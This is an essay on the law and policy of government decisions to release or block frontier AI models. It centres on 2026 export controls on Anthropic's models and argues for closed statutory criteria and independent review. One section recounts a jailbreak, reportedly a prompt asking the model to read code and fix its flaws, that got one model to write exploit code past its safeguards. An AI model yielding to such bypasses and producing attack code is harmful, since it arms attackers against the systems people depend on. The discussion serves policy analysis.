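# Independent commissions and closed statutory criteria in decisions to release frontier AI models

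## Releasing or withholding a frontier model, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models, and the same model may write software, summarise a contract and help a chemist plan an experiment. Releasing a model to customers therefore also makes its harmful uses available, and the company may not know all of them at release. In the United States, companies long decided for themselves when a model was ready. Governments have now begun to stop releases, delay them or attach conditions, sometimes without publishing their reasons. Two legal devices could constrain such decisions: a closed list of the grounds on which a government may act, and an independent commission that decides, approves or reviews what an executive agency does.

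*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can serve many different tasks.) The definition covers models that only might have such capabilities, because these can appear unexpectedly. The researchers conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation. Legislators have since turned to a cruder measure, computing power. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can usually work out beforehand whether a training run will cross that threshold. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and a model below the threshold may be more harmful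 than one above it.

### The stages of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use, and it tends to happen in steps. The developer's own staff use the model first. Selected customers may get access next, often under contracts that restrict how they use it. Public access follows, through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In all these steps, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, directly or through a cloud provider. Some developers also publish the weights, which are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy.

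Statutes may define deployment more narrowly. California's law counts only third-party access as deployment, and exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use falls under separate reporting duties, but it still belongs among the stages of release because a capable model with access to a company's systems can do damage before any customer has used it.

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts from its staff, selected customers or the public. Anthropic did so in June 2026, pausing every user's access to two of its models when a US government directive barred foreign nationals from them (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). A developer cannot withdraw published weights, because the copies sit on machines it cannot reach, and their holders can retrain them to weaken the safeguards. *When Models Are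 so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. An order about weights therefore has to come before publication, while a late order against a hosted model is disruptive but workable.

Withdrawing a model does not undo what users have already done with it. Attack code that the model wrote before it was withdrawn, for example, will still run. Theft can also put a model's weights into circulation at any stage, including internal use, so California requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

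### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The main reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, says that in testing the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) on its own in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill can help defenders repair code or attackers break in. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

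For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions, before it let staff use an early version widely from 24 February.

No rule appears to have compelled Anthropic's April decision to withhold the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on dangerous capabilities, did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low overall. It thought the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It withheld the model because of a judgement about cyberattacks that lay outside the policy's requirements. The programmer Simon Willison called the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The judgement may well have been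 sound, but it was wholly discretionary.

At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to extend access to Mythos to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported objection was a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic replied, in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing capacity was not a constraint. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it had started with. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

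One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes new safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a separate version, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. No outside body had to agree that enough had changed in that week to justify the release.

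### Five jobs, in one pair of hands or several

Any private or public regime for releasing models involves five tasks: writing the grounds for refusing a release, testing the model, deciding whether to release it, reviewing the decision, and enforcing it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did nearly all of this itself. It wrote the policy and then went beyond it. It ran most of the tests, although outside groups, including government organisations, also examined the model. It made the decision, revised it over the following weeks, and enforced it by controlling who could access the model.

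An example shows why it matters how these jobs are divided. Suppose a developer wants to release a model and a ministry objects. The model helps experienced programmers find software flaws slightly faster than they can with existing public models, and it gives beginners no useful help. The developer has also just turned down a contract with the ministry.

If the ministry does all five jobs, it can name "national security" as the ground, test the model in its own laboratory, block the release, hear the developer's objection and fine the developer for disobedience. Nobody outside the ministry can then tell whether it kept the model off the market because of the software flaws or because of the contract.

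Suppose instead that, in the same dispute over the same model, a statute lets the ministry block the model only if it enables a beginner to carry out a serious cyberattack. An outside laboratory tests the model and finds that it does not. The ministry issues a blocking order anyway. A commission compares the order with the statutory criterion and the test result, and sets the order aside. The courts enforce only orders that the commission has upheld, so the developer releases the model, which is the opposite of the earlier outcome.

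Dividing the decision can delay urgent action. If the laboratory had found that a beginner could carry out the attack, a ministry acting alone could have stopped the model that afternoon. Under the divided regime, the commission would have had to meet quickly, or an interim order would have been needed until it could. A formal division also achieves little if the minister can dismiss the commissioners at will or choose a compliant laboratory.

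An agency's mandate is the purposes and powers that a statute gives it. In the example, the ministry's mandate covered cyberattacks but not winning contracts. Closed criteria are a complete list, in the statute, of the grounds on which a decision may rest, so a decision on any other ground is unlawful. The legislature's sentence about beginners is such a list, with only one ground. "National security" is an open standard, a broad test that leaves the decision-maker to decide what it covers. An independent commission is a body of several members, with a basis in law, whose decisions the government of the day cannot direct.

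Statutes often mix closed and open language. New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the Act defined critical harm fairly precisely, as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from specified types of model conduct. The word "unreasonable", however, left room for argument. An amendment of March 2026 removed the prohibition.

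### What the American states require

None of the three state laws on frontier AI gives an official the power to stop a release because the model is dangerous. They mainly require disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, and the injunctions that the Act mentions protect whistleblowers. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in effect from January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of $3 million for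 repeat violations. It also bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This condition resembles a licence but involves no safety test, since the statement concerns names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a filing condition like New York's and also relies on civil penalties.

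These states thus leave the grounds for the decision, much of the testing and the decision with the company. They enforce, in part, the company's own promise. If a large developer's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk and the developer releases one anyway, it may have to pay a penalty. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty amounts to 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That may deter a firm that cares about its reputation, but it is unlikely to stop one that expects a large commercial gain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the California approach as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the basis for them, and public bodies check the claims.

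### Two ways to be wrong

A release regime can let out a dangerous model. It can also wrongly block a model that is safe, or one that the agency really objects to for reasons unrelated to the dangers the law addresses. Anderljung and colleagues recognized the tension between these errors in 2023, when they warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

In a simplified case, let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit society loses when a regulator blocks a safe one. To minimise expected losses, the regulator should block the model when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1 per cent. A regulator who applied this threshold correctly to a hundred models, each with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, would block all of them, and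 on average 98 would be safe. A high ratio of *H* to *B* can therefore justify blocking many safe models, so it is important not to understate *B*.

Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that *B* can be substantial even for a model with dangerous skills. By June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. If a government had blocked their access, attackers would have had more time to find the same flaws first. *H* is also uncertain. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If they do, blocking one developer would delay the harm but might not prevent it. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to repair their software. A government can also lift a mistaken block, though it can't recover the lost time, whereas it cannot recall weights once they are published.

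The formula does not prevent officials from blocking a model for the wrong reason. An official who blocks a model to punish its developer has not considered *p*, so raising the threshold would not change the decision. The decision may even be right if the model happens to be dangerous, and a check on results alone would miss the abuse. To detect it, someone outside the agency has to be able to demand the official's actual reasons and compare them with those the statute allows.

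## How the US government stopped two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department imposed the controls by private letter three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

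### A voluntary review

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. A model above the test's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days run only up to the first release to selected customers.

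Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured this limit because he feared that licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Section 5, however, preserves every power that departments already hold by law. The order therefore gave the Commerce Department no new power to license AI, but the department could still demand a licence if export law already allowed it to.

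The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary review misses any major developer that declines to take part.

### Nineteen days

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those on its own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. The requirement would last until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers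 export controls, revised or rescinded it in another letter, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company would comply and that it believed the order was based on a misunderstanding.

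More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, what criteria would end the restriction, and who in the administration would decide.

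On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return for selected customers. It did not mention Fable 5, the public version, which stayed off.

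The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. Some of this continued existing work. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

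### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters ordinarily check a public list to learn whether their product needs a licence for a given destination. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, even if the list does not require one. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment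 to specific customers in China, but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), says BIS may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter also covered people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported offensive skills gave BIS some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that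 concern.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A new AI model fits that description more easily. But the four House members read the next paragraph, § 4817(b)(2), as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it.

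Neither provision applies without an export. Under the regulations, an export can be either sending an item out of the country or a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights probably receives such a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights fit export law most clearly. A customer in Paris receives only the model's answers to prompts, not the weights.

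BIS had long treated comparable services as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access alone does not release a technology, because it does not reveal it. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

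The department could answer that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release. It points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

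Rozenshtein raises a different theory, in which the model's output is the export. If a model writes attack software, that output might count as "information necessary" to develop a controlled item. This theory could support a restriction on dangerous outputs, but it is harder to apply to the two entire models that Lutnick's letter named. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But the theories fit Anthropic's foreign engineers much better than its ordinary customers, who were most of the people the shutdown affected.

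BIS could probably have acted more publicly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical parameters it considers a concern and publish a control in a holding category for newly restricted items, so that every developer would know the threshold.

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also cites a limit in a separate emergency-powers statute that protects "informational materials" from control. The government lifted the controls one week after the filing, which may have left the court nothing to vacate. No ruling appears to have followed, and export-control decisions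 are hard to challenge in court.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Both sides trace the June order to a jailbreak that another company had found. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

By the government's account, the finding was serious and Anthropic was uncooperative. An administration official told Axios on 12 June that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

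Officials gave other reasons too. The one who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reported a concern that Anthropic had opened Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better safeguards would address the jailbreak and a shorter customer list would address the links to China, but Anthropic could do little about the security of the government's computers. The letter of 12 June did not specify which problem the company had to solve.

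Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. On 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

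If those comparisons are right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular skills from attackers. But the comparisons come from Anthropic's own tests, and neither of its two statements addresses the alleged refusal to pause. A narrow bypass can also be a sign that worse ones are possible. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

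Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement makes it harder to see the case for an immediate worldwide cut-off, though the old safeguards may still have had a serious gap.

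### No interagency review

In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. Kessler's explanation concerned such letters in general, so it does not settle the House members' question about § 4817, which has its own process.

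Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that function belonged to another part of the department, CAISI.

He was also asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward when the order was voluntary. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer can still decline the review, but it may then face a licence requirement.

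### GPT-5.6 and the approved organisations

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor called them government-approved, which would mean that officials could veto OpenAI's choice of customers and were not merely informed of it.

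OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company accepted the delay as the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Isaac Holmberg, 2026) reported that general release was set for 9 July, so the restricted phase lasted about two weeks. No public order compelled OpenAI to comply, but Anthropic's public model was still offline, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason not to treat the request as optional.

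The list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 remained in place after the licence requirement that had produced it ended on 30 June. Anthropic said that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Project Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) writes that roughly 100 organisations had access in early August under unpublished criteria. She calls this industrial policy without accountability. An approved bank or utility can search its software for flaws with a tool that its competitors lack, while a small firm or a university has no published test to meet.

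### A secret framework and a "morally binding" accord

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it declined to publish it. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Emily Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would receive the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories had to guess what the thresholds were and who was on the list of trusted partners.

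The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. Excluding open models spares their developers a burden, but it also exempts the only kind of release that a later order cannot reverse.

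On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, undergo outside evaluation, and have an independent board-level committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Joe Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

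In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force, though Duball describes Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. The commitments cover companies' internal practices and, as publicly described, do not limit when the government may stop a model.

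### What the process lacked

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected that this block had not come through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process grounded in technical facts. The block lacked four things that an ordinary licensing decision has.

Lutnick cited legal provisions, but developers could not learn from them which capabilities would make a model need a licence. The government could have published that threshold without revealing its testing methods. De Mooy notes that it has for decades published thresholds in export rules, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

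The government also had no fixed deadline. The June letter stayed in effect until BIS chose to replace it, and OpenAI could promise its customers only "the coming weeks". The executive order mentions 30 days, but De Mooy finds no rule on when they start, what justifies an extension, or whether a developer may release its model once they expire.

The government gave no written reasons for imposing the controls or for relaxing them. It presented its evidence to Anthropic verbally when the controls began. When Lutnick relaxed them for Mythos 5, he wrote that safeguards were appropriate but did not say what standard they had met.

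The process also offered no appeal outside the department. Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's online portal, but that meant asking the department that had imposed the requirement. The executive order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. OpenAI's position was even weaker, because the government had made a request and apparently issued no decision that the company could contest.

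## How a closed list of legal grounds limits a decision

A closed list of legal grounds limits an agency mainly through the conditions attached to each danger on the list. If a statute let an agency block a model only for "cyberattacks" and set no further conditions, the agency could still block almost any model, because any model that writes software can help someone write malicious software.

### The parts of a criterion

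A statute of this kind usually begins with a trigger that determines which models are reviewed. The trigger is commonly a threshold of computing power, which De Mooy calls a screen rather than a definition of risk. A developer can keep a training run just below the threshold, and work after training can change what a model can do while using too little computing power to cross it. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group, also recommends computing power as an initial filter, alongside tests of capability. Crossing the threshold should therefore start a review, but should not be treated as proof that a model is dangerous.

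The listed risk is a kind of event, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A minimum level of harm separates catastrophes from ordinary crime. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets this minimum at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Likelihood is easy to confuse with imminence, which is how soon a harm may come. A model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe three years from now may be dangerous enough to stop, but the danger is not imminent. If the statute requires imminence, the agency has to wait, and if the developer publishes the model's weights in the meantime, the agency loses its only chance to act.

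The causal link connects the harm to the particular model. Without it, an agency could block a chatbot merely because criminals use chatbots. The usual test is how much the model adds to what people can already do. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model. With a baseline like that, Anthropic's evidence in June that rival models could find the same software flaws might count for little.

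The standard of proof is how sure the agency has to be, which is different from how likely the harm is. A statute can require the agency to show that it is more likely than not that a model carries at least a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the statute is carelessly drafted and instead requires the agency to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, the agency could not block the sale of a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing one.

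Finally, the statute can set a closed list of outcomes. De Mooy proposes five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or restriction under an identified legal authority. Each would need written reasons tied to published standards. Officials could still have limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers under such a list, but they would have had to issue a decision and explain it.

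### The elements as one rule

Together, these elements make a rule. A block is lawful only if the model meets the trigger, at least one listed risk meets every element, and no milder measure would do. For a model *M* and a list of risks *R*:

A block on *M* is lawful only if *T*(*M*) holds and at least one risk *r* in *R* satisfies all of *H*(*r*), *L*(*r*), *C*(*M*, *r*) and *N*(*M*, *r*).

Here *T* means that the model meets the trigger, *H* that the harm would be large enough, *L* that the harm is likely or imminent enough, *C* that the model contributes enough to it, and *N* that no milder measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

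Adding a risk to the list widens the agency's power, while adding an element narrows it. All the elements must hold for the same risk. If a model is certain to help with petty fraud and has a remote chance of helping to start a pandemic, the agency cannot combine the certainty of the fraud with the size of the pandemic to make a sufficient case.

A long list of elements can also make a case harder to prove. If the agency is 80 per cent sure of each of *H*, *L*, *C* and *N*, and the four are independent, it is only about 41 per cent sure that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The agency wins if each element must be more likely than not, but loses on the same evidence if all four together must be more likely than not. The statute should specify which test applies.

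### One model under two standards

Larch is an invented model that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An invented statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists three risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and escape from the developer's control. To act on one of these risks, the agency must show it is more likely than not that the risk has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage within two years of release, and that the model gives substantially more help than public sources and existing models do.

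An outside laboratory asks novices to carry out a harmless procedure that stands in for one step in making a pathogen. With older models, 8 of 50 succeed. The table varies the other facts and compares the invented statute with a law that allows a block whenever "national security" requires it.

| Facts about Larch | Closed criteria | "National security" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 novices succeed with Larch | No block: Larch adds almost nothing | Block possible |
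| 30 of 50 succeed, but a filter cuts this to 9 | Release with the filter | Block possible |
| 30 of 50 succeed, and the developer wants to publish the weights, so users could remove the filter | Block, if the agency also proves the size and likelihood of harm | Block possible |
| 9 of 50 succeed, and officials want to give a rival company time to catch up | No block | Block possible, if officials call the rival strategically important |
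| 9 of 50 succeed, but Larch greatly speeds up the building of more powerful AI | No block: the risk is not on the list | Block possible |

A careful official could reach a sensible answer in every row under the open standard. But the standard would not require one, and a reviewer would have little basis for faulting a bad answer. The closed criteria protect the developer in the cases of the tiny improvement, the effective filter and the favoured rival. In the last case, they may protect the developer in a way that harms the public.

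The criteria still require judgement. To block publication of the weights, the agency has to infer a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths from 22 extra successes in a laboratory. It must estimate how many people would try, how many other steps they would have to master, and how often an attempt would kill on that scale. The statute specifies which estimates the agency must make and defend, but not their values.

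### May block, must block, must approve

The words "lawful only if" limit when the agency may block a release but don't require it to block one. Even if Larch's weights met every element, the agency could still let the developer publish them. This discretion lets the agency weigh the benefits of release, but it also allows favouritism, because the agency could block one company's model and allow another's that is just as dangerous.

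A legislature can close that gap by requiring the agency to block any model that meets the criteria. This requirement protects the public if the agency is timid or too close to the industry. The drawback appears in cases like Mythos Preview, where defenders needed the model's dangerous skill to repair their own systems. A mandatory block makes sense only if the law also allows a restricted release.

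Where a developer needs permission before it can release anything, the law has to give the agency a duty to approve. If the law only limits refusals, the agency can leave the application unanswered. German administrative law calls a decision under such a duty a bound decision (*gebundene Entscheidung*). Once the applicant meets the conditions, the authority has no discretion and must grant the permit. American law has examples too, such as Cox v. New Hampshire (1941), which concerned a statute on parade permits that did not state any criteria. The state's highest court read the statute as giving every applicant a right to a permit, subject only to conditions on time, place and manner, and the US Supreme Court upheld it on that reading.

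If developers may legally release a model unless the agency objects, giving the agency a duty to approve adds little. How much the closed list must specify therefore depends on which of these two designs the law uses.

### Licences for speech in American law

For decades, American courts have required closed criteria for the licensing of speech. On Good Friday in 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, stopped 52 Black marchers who had walked four blocks, mostly on the pavement, without obstructing traffic. The Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth, who had helped lead them, was convicted of parading without a permit. A city ordinance let the City Commission refuse a permit if it thought "the public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required refusal. In Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a law requiring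 a licence before speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide the official.

City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988) applied the same reasoning to a mayor's power to license newspaper racks on public property. The publisher could challenge the law without first applying and being refused, because the mayor's unlimited discretion was itself the harm. Freedman v. Maryland (1965), on a state board that censored films, also required that the censor justify a refusal and that a court be able to review it quickly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw four requirements for AI licensing from these cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden of proof on the government.

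They add, citing Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), that these safeguards do not apply to a scheme that ignores content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. This gives regulators slightly too much latitude. In Thomas, the Court did not require Freedman's procedural safeguards for such schemes, but it still required standards adequate to guide the official's decision and allow a court to review it.

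### Whether releasing a model is speech

None of this binds an AI regime unless the First Amendment covers the release of a model, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that. Mark and Scher, who favour government approval for dangerous models, think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think it probably also protects text that a person produces with a model, as that person's own speech, but probably not weights, because nobody reads trillions of parameters to learn what another person thinks.

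Mark and Scher's main precedent is also an export-control case. Daniel Bernstein, a researcher, sued after the government required him to get a licence before exporting his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated his source code as expression. Mark and Scher read the ruling as not extending protection to object code, which instructs only a machine, and they compare model weights to object code. The ruling does not bind later courts. Two other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and judges have often upheld restrictions aimed at what a program does.

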